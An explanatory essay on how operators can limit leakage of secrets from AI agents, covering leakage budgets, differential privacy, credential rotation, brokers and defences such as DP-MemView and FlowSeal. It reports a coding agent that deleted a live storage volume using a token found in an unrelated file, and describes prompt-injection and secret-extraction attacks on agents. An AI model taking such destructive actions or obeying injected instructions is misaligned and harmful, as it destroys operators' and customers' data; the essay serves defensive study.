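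Much of this performance depended on the exceptions. When the researchers replaced the checking model with a rule that blocked every message to an unknown recipient, the agent completed no harmless tasks. When they let all those messages through, it completed 79.4 per cent of them, but one of the attacks obtained 24.9 per cent of the sensitive items.

FlowSeal also withheld information too often. In tests where the owner would consent if asked, it shared the requested information only 32.7 per cent of the time, compared with 61 to 86 per cent for the other defences, partly because its agent asked for consent less often. Shim and colleagues acknowledge that the checking model might approve several messages that each look harmless but together disclose a protected fact.

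### Comparing the defences

The figures in the last column come from different tests, so they show the kind of loss better than its relative size.

| Defence | What it limits | What it assumes | What it costs in useful output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on single outputs | Whole values that it recognises | The secret appears in a known form | Some false alarms |
| Record across sessions (Muttineni and colleagues) | What one person could work out | The operator can link sessions and recognise fragments | 2% of honest learners' problems unfinished |
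| Standard form (Pandey and colleagues) | Bits per message, 0.028 in their test | A short list of answers is enough | All free text |
| Exit monitor (Metere) | Estimated rate to each destination | Its estimates cover the channels in use | Rewording, delays and some blocked messages |
| Verifier (Tailor) | Total bits in a conversation | The allowances for other channels are correct | Free wording, and 27.5 seconds per turn with full proofs |
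| FIDES (Costa and colleagues) | Where labelled data can go | Labels are correct and exceptions are few | Completed tasks fell from 84% to 50% |
| FlowSeal (Shim and colleagues) | Where protected records can go | The checking model rarely makes mistakes | Two-thirds of authorised sharing failed |

The most promising way to protect the refund code is to keep it away from the agent. An ordinary program could store the code, compare it with what someone types, and send the agent only whether the two match. The agent could still write free-text replies to customers about kettles, but those replies could reveal nothing about the code beyond the results of past checks. The shop would then need to watch only those results, and it could limit the number of guesses.

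This works because the agent never needed to know the code. But an AI medical assistant has to read a patient's history to give sensible advice, so its answers will depend on that history. Restricting its answers to a standard form would remove much of the advice. The operator can still control who receives the answers, but has to accept that some of the history will leak to those people.

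## Can outputs be held to a leakage budget?

When an agent's answers have to depend on a secret, an operator can still try to limit the total leak by setting a leakage budget. Before releasing each output, a program subtracts an amount from the budget based on how much the output might reveal about the secret. If too little of the budget remains for the next output, the program can refuse to answer, send a fixed reply or make the answer vaguer.

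The running total of leakage has to be kept outside the agent, because a stateless session has no record of what earlier sessions have revealed. Outputs also have to be counted against the budget one at a time. Otherwise, two sessions that finish together could both use the same remaining budget.

The simplest leakage budget is measured in bits. If the shop allowed a total leak of 1 bit about its refund code and each reply leaked at most 0.01 bit, the budget would cover 100 replies. The sum bound justifies adding the leaks this way as long as the code is the only thing connecting the replies. But leakage in bits is an average, so the replies could stay within budget even if one in 2,000 gave away the whole code.

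### Accounting for the worst case

Differential privacy limits the worst case instead, and it has the best-developed rules for adding up charges. Researchers designed it for statistics about groups of people, where changing one person's record should barely affect the published results. At the shop, the thing that might change is the refund code. The limit is a number called epsilon (ε). A reply meets it if, for any two possible codes x and x′ and any set S of possible replies,

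P(reply in S | x) ≤ e^ε × P(reply in S | x′)

With an ε of 0, changing the code doesn't change how likely any reply is, which is the noninterference ideal. With an ε of 0.1, changing the code can make a reply at most about 10.5 per cent more likely. The telltale phrase from earlier, which is slightly more common when the code is even, has an ε of about 0.04.

An agent that occasionally writes out the code has no finite ε, because a reply containing that code would never occur if the code were different. A looser version of the rule allows for rare failures by adding a small probability, delta (δ), to the right-hand side.

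Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, set out two rules for the total over many outputs. Under basic composition, the epsilons simply add up, so 100 replies at 0.1 each have a total of 10. Advanced composition often gives a lower total. For k outputs that each have the same ε and no δ of their own, it is

ε(total) = kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ))

For 100 replies at 0.1, with a δ of one in a million, the two parts are about 1.05 and 5.26, which makes 6.3.

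Advanced composition gives a smaller bound on total leakage because replies often point in opposite directions. A reply with the telltale phrase is slight evidence that the code is even, and a reply without it is slight evidence that the code is odd. Basic composition allows for all 100 replies pointing the same way. Advanced composition relies on this being very unlikely, and δ covers the rare runs in which the evidence builds up faster than the formula allows.

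The difference matters for a four-digit code. The last column below shows the highest possible chance of guessing the code in one try if all codes were equally likely at first.

| Replies | Total ε | Largest change in the odds between two codes | Highest chance of guessing the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 times | 0.011% |
| 100, basic composition | 10 | 22,000 times | 69% |
| 100, advanced composition | 6.3 | 550 times | 5.2% |

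The last two rows cover the same replies and differ only in how the total is calculated. At this ε and δ, advanced composition gives a lower total than simple addition only when there are at least 35 replies.

Both rules assume that each reply uses fresh randomness, so they don't cover shares from Shamir's scheme, which have a hidden random value in common. Covering those shares would require counting against the budget what each output reveals to someone who has read all the earlier ones.

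### When nobody knows how many questions will come

An operator doesn't know in advance how many questions a customer will ask. The usual composition rules let an observer choose each question based on earlier answers, but only if the operator has fixed the number of questions and the ε of each answer beforehand. Rogers and colleagues give the example of an analyst who keeps asking until an answer exceeds some threshold. Nobody can tell how many questions that will take, so the total ε can't be stated at the start.

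They proposed two tools for this situation. A privacy filter enforces a budget. After each answer, it checks the epsilons used so far and either lets the questions continue or stops them. It stops them before the privacy loss exceeds the budget, except with a small probability that the operator sets. A privacy odometer shows a running upper limit on the loss, and that limit has to hold at every point. It needs no budget and does not stop the questions.

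Under basic composition, adding up the epsilons as they occur gives both a valid filter and a valid odometer. *DDUO* (2021), which describes a system for tracking differential privacy while a program runs, notes that choosing the epsilons along the way therefore gives no looser a privacy bound under this rule than fixing them in advance.

Putting the running values into the advanced formula can give a wrong answer, because the loss fluctuates by chance and a limit that almost always holds at one fixed moment is more likely to fail at some point in a long run. Rogers and colleagues built a filter that nearly matches advanced composition, with somewhat worse constants. They also proved that some further loss is unavoidable for odometers, although it grows extremely slowly with the size of the database.

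The shop would want a filter, since it wants to stop the leak. An odometer would suit an operator who prefers to keep answering and wants to know when the secret is no longer safe.

### What should a reply cost?

A filter can only add up ε values that someone has worked out, and nobody knows the ε of a support agent's free text. A database operator does know the ε of each answer, because the operator sets it by choosing how much random noise to add to a count.

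An estimate could be badly wrong. In experiments by Fairoze and colleagues, the leak per reply ranged from almost nothing to at least 2.5 bits, depending on the request. If the shop counted 2.5 bits for every reply, a budget of 1 bit wouldn't allow even one. If it counted only what leaks in ordinary conversation, an observer who chose the revealing requests could learn the code while almost all of the budget still appeared unused.

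Three systems published in 2026 set the charge in different ways.

#### A price list

*PLANTWIN* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets a cloud model plan work on private files without reading them. A program on the user's own machine describes each file through a fixed set of fields, each worth a fixed number of points. Revealing the file's type adds 0.5 points to the file's total, its role adds 2, and a link to another file adds 3. Repeating a field the model has already seen adds nothing. When a file's total would exceed its limit, the program withholds further fields.

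Each field looks harmless alone, but together they can identify a file. In a test without budgets, a simulated adversary had to match a description to the right file among 15 candidates. With only the file's type, it succeeded 33.5 per cent of the time. Adding the role raised this to 78.6 per cent, and a full description raised it to 94.1 per cent.

To see how the budgets run down, Yu and colleagues kept the same accounts open through 58 tasks. By the end, files in all ten subject areas had used up their budgets, and the program had excluded eight objects entirely. The average quality of the plans, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.773 to 0.767. Quality on coding tasks fell much further, from 0.753 to 0.520, but improvements on other tasks offset most of that drop in the average. In a separate test, cutting the budgets to a quarter of their normal size lowered average quality from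 0.80 to 0.51.

Assigning points to each field works here because a file has a limited number of fields to reveal. The point values are also a matter of judgement, and Yu and colleagues don't present them as an information-theoretic guarantee. The identification test shows the danger without budgets, so it can't show how much budgets reduce it.

#### Word probabilities

Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Only Disclosure*, calculate the charge while the answer is being written. In their system, ADLER, a small model on the user's device reads a private document, and a stronger model in the cloud helps with the answer. The cloud model sees only what the user approves, such as the question, plus the answer so far. It supplies probabilities for the next word, and the device shifts them towards words that the document supports. The charge for each word is

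D = Σ μ(w) ln(μ(w)/p(w))

Here p(w) is the probability of the word w without the document, μ(w) is its probability after the shift, and the sum runs over all possible words. The result is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. If the device raises the probability of "yes" from 50 to 90 per cent and lowers "no" from 50 to 10, it uses 0.37 nats of the budget. As the budget runs low, the device shifts the probabilities less. Once the budget is used up, the rest of the answer does not draw on the document.

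With no limit, the median answer to a question about a document had an upper bound on leakage of 10 nats, and two-thirds of answers had a bound of 16 nats or less. Ten nats is 14.4 bits, more than the refund code contains. An answer may reveal much less than its bound, but the full bound has to count against the budget.

Answers to maths problems take up far more of the leakage budget, 52 to 72 nats on average, because every step of the working uses the private numbers. With the smaller of the two local models, a 16-nat limit reduced accuracy from 77 to 1 per cent, no better than the cloud model without the numbers. In an alternative that leaked nothing, the cloud model wrote a program and the device ran it on the private numbers, reaching 69 per cent accuracy.

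Yuan and colleagues also hid a random six-digit code in 96 documents and asked for it in half of the tests. ADLER's answers contained the code in 46 of 48 cases without a limit, and in none with a budget of 4 or 16 nats.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than that result. At 4 nats, a reader of the answer could still have up to a 34 per cent chance of guessing the code, because the budget limits only the average leakage, so the answer could give away the whole code about a third of the time. At 16 nats there is no guarantee. Holding the chance to one in a thousand would require a budget of 0.006 nats.

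For comparison, the researchers tested a design in which the local model sends drafts to the cloud for approval. Its answers never contained the code, but in 5 of 48 cases the code reached the cloud in drafts that the cloud model rejected. Measuring leakage only in finished answers would have missed these cases.

In the experiments, each answer started with a new budget. Yuan and colleagues point out that budgets add up across answers, so the ledger should cover the whole document. Ten answers with a budget of 4 nats each could use 40 nats in total, nearly three times the information in the six-digit code.

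#### Charging for a choice instead of the text

*DP-MemView* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) avoids calculating how much of the leakage budget the text uses. In its example, a personal assistant remembers that its user has diabetes. A meal-planning app sends the assistant ordinary questions about dinner. No reply mentions the diagnosis, but a series of low-sugar suggestions reveals it.

In DP-MemView, a trusted program reads the memories and chooses an instruction from a fixed public list. One instruction might be to give advice that takes blood sugar into account, and another is always generic. The model that writes the reply receives the question, the chosen instruction and the earlier conversation, but never the memories. Its replies can't reveal more about the memories than the chosen instructions did, so only the choice of instruction counts toward the leakage budget.

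The program makes that choice partly at random. The probability of choosing instruction v is proportional to

exp(ε u(v) / 2Δ)

Here u(v) is a score for how useful instruction v would be, and Δ is the most that any score could change if the protected memories were different. More useful instructions are more likely to be chosen, but a small ε keeps the difference in probability small. If scores run from 0 to 1, Δ is 1 and ε is two-thirds, the best instruction is only 1.4 times as likely to be chosen as the worst.

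Each protected fact has its own leakage budget. If a memory bears on both the user's diabetes and their debts, reading it uses some of both budgets. If either budget has too little left, the program uses the generic instruction, which uses none.

In the main test, each fact had a total budget of 2 and each choice used two-thirds of a unit, so three choices used up the budget. After 16 questions, a classifier predicted from the replies whether the user's memories contained the fact. A score of 0.5 means random guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

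| What the reply-writing model received | Classifier's score across three models |
|---|---|
| The memories themselves | 0.84–0.94 |
| The memories, with a filter on its replies | 0.79–0.89 |
| An instruction chosen by DP-MemView | 0.49–0.54 |

With DP-MemView, the model tailored its advice to the user about as well as when it saw the memories themselves. The random choice sometimes led it to give advice for a condition that nothing in the user's memories suggested, but it did this less often than when it saw the memories.

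Kim and colleagues then removed the safeguards one at a time for one of the models. When the program always picked the highest-scoring instruction, the classifier's score rose from 0.49 to 0.75. Without the limit on the total, the score was 0.60, and the questions used 5.33 units of the leakage budget instead of 2. In another version, the program charged only one account when a memory affected several. The ledger showed that a fact had used 2 units when it had actually used 4, so an operator reading it would have seen nothing wrong.

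The guarantee allows much more leakage than the experiment found. With a total ε of 2, an observer's odds that a fact is true could rise by a factor of up to 7.4, which would raise their estimate of the chance that someone has diabetes from 50 to 88 per cent. The guarantee also depends on a complete list of the memories that could reveal each fact, which would be hard to compile for a real person.

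The three budgets protect different things from different observers.

| System | What the budget protects | From whom | What happens when it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTwin (Yu and colleagues) | The identity of private files | A cloud model that plans work on them | The program withholds further details |
| ADLER (Yuan and colleagues) | A private document | A cloud model that helps write the answer | The answer stops drawing on the document |
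| DP-MemView (Kim and colleagues) | Selected facts about a user | An outside app that questions the assistant | The assistant gives generic advice |

None of them protects an operator's own secret from the public. DP-MemView comes closest to what the shop would need, because its privacy accounting covers a whole series of replies to an outsider.

### Budgets by volume

A company can limit how much data leaves, whatever the data contains, so that it doesn't have to estimate how much each output reveals. In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict how fast data can flow out of the secure environments that hold its models' weights. A thief would have to move an enormous amount of data, and security systems could notice the unusual traffic and block it. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until stealing the weights undetected would be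 very difficult, even for somebody who had already broken into much of its network.

This protection depends entirely on the size of the secret. Suppose a company limits output so that copying one terabyte of model weights would take a year. That limit would still allow about 250,000 bits per second, enough to send a 128-bit key in half a millisecond. A volume limit low enough to stop the key would also block nearly all other output.

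In the October 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as rigorous as the existing ones, although the specific tools may change. Anthropic also plans to run models in isolated environments in the near future. The public roadmap leaves out some security details and doesn't mention egress limits, so it doesn't show whether they have become stricter.

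### One account or many?

An operator also has to decide who shares a leakage budget. Suppose the shop somehow knew that the telltale phrase was its only leak, with an ε of 0.04 per reply, and set a total budget of 1. Under basic composition, that budget would allow 25 replies. At one reply every 20 seconds, it would run out in a little over eight minutes.

By then, an observer could correctly guess whether a code was odd or even about 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. The account must allow for a worst case of 73 per cent, so it would shut down the support agent long before the leak became serious.

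Giving each customer a separate account would keep the agent running, but the observer could pose as many different customers. With 400 identities and 25 replies each, the observer would get 10,000 replies without any account exceeding its limit. That was enough in the earlier example to tell odd from even. The same problem would arise with DP-MemView if two apps had separate budgets of 2 and pooled what they learned. Together they could shift the odds by a factor of up to 55, compared with 7.4 for one app alone.

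The budget therefore has to belong to the secret and be shared by all observers. But then anyone could disrupt the shop by asking questions until the budget ran out, even without learning anything about the code. Giving a generic fallback reply would do less damage than shutting down completely, and the shop could start a new budget by changing the code, but customers would still get worse answers in the meantime.

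### The budget race

An attacker may also be able to choose which information leaks within the budget. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) studies agents that read emails or web pages containing an attacker's hidden instructions. It uses a computer proof checker to establish which small example agents leak more than they would if they ignored those instructions.

In an example called Budget Race, an agent has a budget of one message per run. Its task is to read an email and reply with the user's calendar, but the email tells it to send a private reset code. If the agent sends the code first, that uses up the budget and the monitor blocks the calendar reply. The user's task fails, and the attacker gets the secret even though the monitor enforced the budget correctly, because the whole code fits in one message.

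Reversing the order solves the problem in this example. In Budget First, the agent sends the calendar before it reads the email, so no budget remains for a message the attacker wants. Dongol proves that, in the model, this order is secure against every attack that works by getting the agent to send something, and recommends spending budgets before untrusted content arrives. A support agent can't follow that advice, because it has to read a customer's message before answering.

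A refusal can also leak a secret. In another of Dongol's examples, a secret setting determines whether the agent may use an internal tool. An attacker who sees the refusal learns the setting, even though the agent never sends it. A leakage budget would have the same weakness if the amount deducted depended on the secret, because the point at which the budget ran out could reveal it. DP-MemView avoids this by using only public information and what it has already released to decide how much to deduct and whether enough budget remains. If two users' memories differ only in a protected fact and their released histories are the same, their budgets run out at the same point.

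### When one bit is too many

How much a budget protects depends on how much an observer needs to learn. With a total ε of 2, the chance of guessing a random 128-bit key stays negligible, and the chance of guessing the refund code in one try rises from 0.01 per cent to at most 0.07 per cent. But if one person in a hundred has a disease, an observer's estimate that a particular person has it could rise from 1 to 7 per cent. An estimate that starts at 50 per cent could rise much further, as in the diabetes example.

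Counting leakage in bits is especially risky for yes-or-no facts, since strategic confinement concerns cases where leaking a single bit does most of the harm. Differential privacy handles this better in one respect, because its limit applies to every fact about the protected data, whatever the observer already knows. The operator therefore doesn't have to predict which fact an attacker will choose. But the limit doesn't cover data without a privacy account, and in DP-MemView somebody has to decide which facts get one.

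A budget strict enough to protect such a fact may allow very few replies. To keep an observer's confidence in the fact from rising from 50 per cent to above 55 per cent, the total ε can be at most 0.2. At 0.1 per reply, that allows two replies, but a medical assistant may need to answer the same patient's questions for years.

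## How much does changing credentials help?

A leakage budget eventually runs out, but if the secret is a password, key or token, the operator can replace it, disable the old one and start again with a full budget. This is called credential rotation, and it protects the credential only if each version expires before an observer has learned enough to use it.

### The race in numbers

Suppose the shop's support agent also holds a random 128-bit token, which it sends to the order system whenever it looks up a parcel. The shop runs 2,000 sessions a day, and each session leaks at most 0.05 bits about the token. By the sum bound,

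leakage about one token ≤ bits per session × sessions per day × lifetime in days

| Token's lifetime | Sessions | Most that can leak about one token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 14,000 | 128 bits (the whole token) |
| 1 day | 2,000 | 100 bits |
| 1 hour | 83 | 4.2 bits |
| 1 session | 1 | 0.05 bits |

Losing 100 bits would leave 28 bits unknown, or about 270 million equally likely tokens, and a computer could try them all if it had a way to test them. Losing 4.2 bits would leave nearly 124 bits unknown, which is far too many possibilities to search. With hourly changes, the agent may leak just as much over the day, but those 100 bits are spread across 24 tokens, 23 of which no longer work.

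The calculation assumes that the sessions' outputs are independent given the token, unlike the shares in Shamir's scheme. Each new token must also be random and unrelated to the last one, or what the observer learned about the old token would help reveal the new one. The order system must also reject old tokens, or an observer who obtained one could keep using it.

An observer can also speed up the leak by opening more sessions. Someone who posed as 2,000 customers within an hour could learn up to 100 bits of a token that is replaced hourly. The shop could prevent this by replacing the token after a set number of sessions instead. To limit the leak to one bit per token, it would need a new token every 20 sessions, or about every 14 minutes at the normal pace.

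Like other limits in bits, the 0.05-bit limit may be only an average, in which case an agent could meet it by writing out the whole token in one session out of 2,560. With hourly changes, any given token would then have about a 3 per cent chance of leaking, but the chance that at least one token leaks during the day would be 54 per cent, the same as with a single daily token. Changing the token hourly doesn't prevent this kind of leak, but it gives the observer at most an hour to use the token instead of up to a day.

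Short secrets are harder to protect. If the four-digit refund code changed every hour, the same leakage rate would still narrow it to about 560 possibilities before each change, and staff would have to learn a new code every hour. In the main test by Fairoze and colleagues, four well-chosen requests were usually enough to recover a four-digit number from one of the models, so an observer might recover the code within minutes, before it changes.

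Cryptographers have proved that the same idea can work for keys with a public half that other people rely on. *Cryptography Against Continuous Memory Attacks* (Dodis, Haralambiev and colleagues, 2010) describes schemes in which users refresh the secret key while the public key stays the same. The schemes remain secure if the leakage between refreshes stays within a limit, however much leaks in total. *Overcoming the Hole In The Bucket* (Brakerski, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) shows how to update a secret key securely even while information about it is leaking. These guarantees apply only to specially designed schemes, so the shop could not get them by refreshing an ordinary key.

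### How long should a key last?

NIST calls the period for which a key is authorised its cryptoperiod. In a draft revision of NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management*, Barker and Barker (2025) explain that a cryptoperiod limits both the time available to break into the place that holds the key and the damage if somebody succeeds. The draft would replace the final version by Barker (2020).

The first row of the table comes from NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, and the others from the draft.

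| Secret | Longest lifetime |
|---|---|
| One-time code that links a login to a person's phone or other device | 10 minutes and one use |
| Key that protects other keys for a single message or communication session | That session |
| Key that encrypts large volumes of data in a short time | About a day or a week |
| Private key that proves identity | One or two years |
| Private key that signs documents | About one to three years |

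Barker and Barker describe their figures as rough guidelines. They prefer one year to two mainly because unauthorised access to a key is more likely over two years. That reasoning suits a key in a locked-down system that an attacker must first break into. A token in the support agent's context is more exposed, because every customer receives text from a model that has read it. At 0.05 bits per session, the whole token could leak in 31 hours, so replacing it once a year would give little protection.

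The 10-minute code is closer to what the shop needs. NIST requires it to be random, at least six digits long and usable only once. If the shop sent a new code to a staff member's phone for each refund, a trace of yesterday's code would be useless to an attacker. NIST also requires a limit on failed attempts for codes this short, and issuing a new code must not reset the count. Otherwise an attacker could keep guessing indefinitely by requesting new codes.

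Changing credentials more often can add risk. Barker and Barker warn that when people distribute keys by hand, each change is another chance to expose a key by mistake, so fewer, better-controlled changes may be wiser. A failed change can also lock out legitimate systems. The shop could change its token every hour only if a program did it.

Changing an encryption key doesn't protect encrypted files that an observer has already copied. The shop can re-encrypt its own copy with a new key, but the observer can still open the stolen copy with the old one. Changing tokens works better because the order system can refuse expired ones.

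### Why people no longer have to change their passwords

NIST gives nearly the opposite advice for passwords. The current edition of its guidance forbids organisations from making people change passwords at regular intervals, which an earlier edition only advised against. Organisations must still force a change if there is evidence that someone has obtained the password.

NIST explains that people choose weaker passwords when they expect to have to change them soon, and that they often create the new password by making a small change to the old one, such as increasing a number by one. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, measured how much this helps an attacker. They took password histories from more than 7,700 defunct accounts at their university and wrote a program that tried likely alterations of an old password.

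Given an old password and unlimited guesses, the program found a later password for 41 per cent of accounts, in an expected time of under three seconds per account. For 17 per cent of accounts, it needed fewer than five guesses on average, few enough to try on a live login page. If the user had altered an old password in one of these ways before, the success rate with unlimited guesses rose to 63 per cent. The researchers had to crack passwords to build their dataset, which may have skewed it towards weaker ones.

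These passwords break the assumption that the new secret is unrelated to the old one. When a program draws 128 random bits for each new token, even a complete copy of the last token doesn't help an attacker guess the next. The case against regular password changes therefore doesn't apply to machine credentials, but it does apply to the refund code if a manager changes it from 4471 to 4472.

A gradual leak may never produce evidence of a compromise, so the operator has to change the token on a schedule instead of waiting for such evidence.

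### Renewing the pieces of a secret that has to stay the same

Some secrets cannot be changed. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) gives the examples of medical records, wills and the formula for Coca-Cola. An organisation can protect such a secret by splitting it into shares and keeping each on a different server, as Shamir proposed. But an intruder who breaks into one server this year and another next year may eventually collect enough shares to reconstruct the secret.

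*How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) had already described this kind of adversary, which moves through a network like a virus. It may eventually infect every machine, but only a fraction of them at any one time, because the defenders clean up machines as fast as it infects new ones.

Herzberg and colleagues' solution is to give every server a new share of the same secret at regular intervals. In the earlier example of Shamir's scheme, the secret was 7 and the shares were points on a line, with all arithmetic modulo 11. To renew the shares, the servers add a second random line whose height at position 0 is zero, so the secret stays at 7. Suppose the second line has a slope of 4:

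| Position | Old share | Amount added | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Any two new shares still give 7. But somebody who combines the old share at position 1 with the new share at position 2 has 10 and 10, and the flat line through them gives a secret of 10 instead of 7. This mixed pair leaves all eleven secrets equally likely, because the two shares come from lines with unrelated slopes.

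In the full scheme, every server contributes its own random line (or a more complicated curve, if recovery takes more than two shares), so no single server controls the change. The servers must then erase their old shares. If a secret has to last five years and the servers renew its shares weekly, an intruder has one week, instead of five years, to break into enough servers to recover the secret. A server that the intruder controls during a renewal counts for both weeks.

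This protects a secret in storage, but it would do little for the support agent. The traces in its replies are of the refund code itself, so they stay just as useful however often the shop renews the stored shares. Proactive sharing would help only if no session had to hold the complete secret. Herzberg and colleagues mention one way to do this, where several servers use their shares to jointly compute a result, such as a digital signature, without assembling the key.

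### Keeping the credential away from the agent

A service called a credential broker can hold the token so that the agent never reads it. *Your engineers are handing private keys to AI agents* (Dodds, 2026), a post on Kody's blog, describes a broker that Kody sells. The agent puts a placeholder in its request where the token should go. The broker fills in the real token only if the operator has approved the request's destination, and it keeps the token out of the agent's context, logs and tool results.

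If the broker works as described, the agent's replies cannot leak the token. It also solves a problem Dodds raises, which is that a key in an agent's context can end up in synced transcripts, stored logs and configuration files, where nobody keeps track of it.

Moving a key out of the agent's instructions gives weaker protection. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) reports that one coding agent could still reach a key stored elsewhere in its runtime environment. *AI Insider Threat* (McDaniel, 2026) argues that an agent can act through any credential it finds, including ones nobody meant to give it. The broker also becomes a valuable target because it holds every key.

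Even with a perfect broker, the agent still has the access that the token provides. Similarly, in one version of Herzberg and colleagues' model, an intruder can never read a server's private key but can use it as a "black-box" to sign messages and decrypt data.

Dodds recounts a case from April 2026 in which an agent did serious damage without disclosing a credential. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a test environment at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. When its credentials didn't match, it decided to delete a storage volume and used a token it found in an unrelated file. Somebody had created the token to manage web domains, but it allowed any operation on the account. The volume held live customer data. The deletion took nine seconds, and PocketOS was missing about three months of reservations and customer records until its hosting company restored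 them from backups.

A broker would have kept that token out of the file. But if PocketOS had approved the hosting company as a destination, the broker could have attached an equally powerful token to the same request. Hourly rotation wouldn't have helped either, because the token was valid when the agent used it. The operator also has to restrict what each token can do, so that a token for managing domains cannot delete data.

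At the shop, a broker would keep the token secret but not the customer records the agent looks up with it, because those records still enter the agent's context.

### How long leaked credentials stay valid

The shop's hourly credential changes would be unusual. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) tracked credentials that had leaked in public code and still worked when the company detected them. GitGuardian sells tools for finding and replacing such credentials, so it has an interest in reporting alarming figures.

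| Year of detection | Share still valid in 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

The share of credentials that still work differs by only 13 percentage points between those detected in 2022 and those detected in 2025. This suggests that owners who don't replace a leaked credential fairly soon often leave it for years. GitGuardian's previous annual report supports this, since 70 per cent of the credentials from 2022 still worked then, according to Help Net Security's *70% of leaked secrets remain active two years later*. If GitGuardian used the same method for both reports, owners replaced fewer than one in ten of the credentials that still worked between the first report and the second.

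GitGuardian attributes the delay partly to fear of outages, because replacing a credential can break whatever still depends on it. Its figures cover only credentials that it could test. GitGuardian (2026) adds in a summary of the report that providers offer no way to validate about 46 per cent of critical secrets. A valid credential may open only an abandoned test account, so these shares don't measure how often leaks cause harm.

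Other evidence is more limited but consistent. *Secrets Sprawl Statistics 2026* (Cankurt, 2026) cites a scan by Truffle Security, which also sells detection tools. The scan found 221,303 different credentials in public training data on Hugging Face that worked at the time, but it doesn't show how long they had been exposed.

TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* reports that in mid-May 2026, somebody used credentials stolen from Microsoft to publish malicious software packages. Microsoft apparently never replaced the credentials, and the same attacker seems to have used them again to compromise 73 of the company's code repositories. The security firm Cloudsmith and the malware-tracking site OpenSourceMalware confirmed the attack.

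Attackers can move much faster than this. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026), a sponsored article by a GitGuardian employee, recounts an intrusion that Microsoft disclosed in November. An AI agent searched public code, found a leaked credential, logged in with it and began taking data from a store of keys five minutes after the search started. The article also cites an FBI alert about related intrusions, some of which went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours.

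The five minutes start when the search starts, not when the credential leaks, so they don't show how soon attackers typically find a newly leaked credential. A token that expires after an hour would have been useless long before an attacker found it in last month's code, but it might still have worked if it had leaked only minutes before the attacker found it. It is therefore much harder to change a credential in time when the whole credential leaks at once. A gradual leak gives the operator more time, because the observer has to collect many outputs before the credential is usable.

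### Secrets that nobody can reissue

Changing credentials protects only secrets that can be replaced. A patient can't replace a leaked diagnosis, and most people keep the same identity number for life. A company can change the password to a confidential document, but this doesn't change its contents or remove copies that outsiders already have.

For these secrets, the count of leaked bits never resets. If each agent session leaked 0.05 bits of a random nine-digit identity number, 600 sessions could reveal the whole number, which would take just over seven hours at 2,000 sessions a day. A yes-or-no diagnosis with even odds holds one bit, so 20 sessions could be enough at the same rate. A patient who consults a medical assistant once a week would reach 20 sessions in about five months, but the observer would also need to see the assistant's replies to that patient.

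Some facts lose their value with time. A company's results are sensitive only until it publishes them, so a slow leak may not matter if publication is a week away. But a diagnosis may need protection for the rest of the patient's life. Barker and Barker count how long information needs protection, whether ten minutes or ten years, as part of its sensitivity.

An organisation can sometimes make a permanent fact less useful to a thief. If a bank accepts an identity number as proof of who is calling, anyone who learns the number can pose as the customer. The bank could ask for a one-time code instead, so the number alone would no longer be enough. This doesn't work for a diagnosis, because the patient can be harmed just by an employer or relative knowing it.
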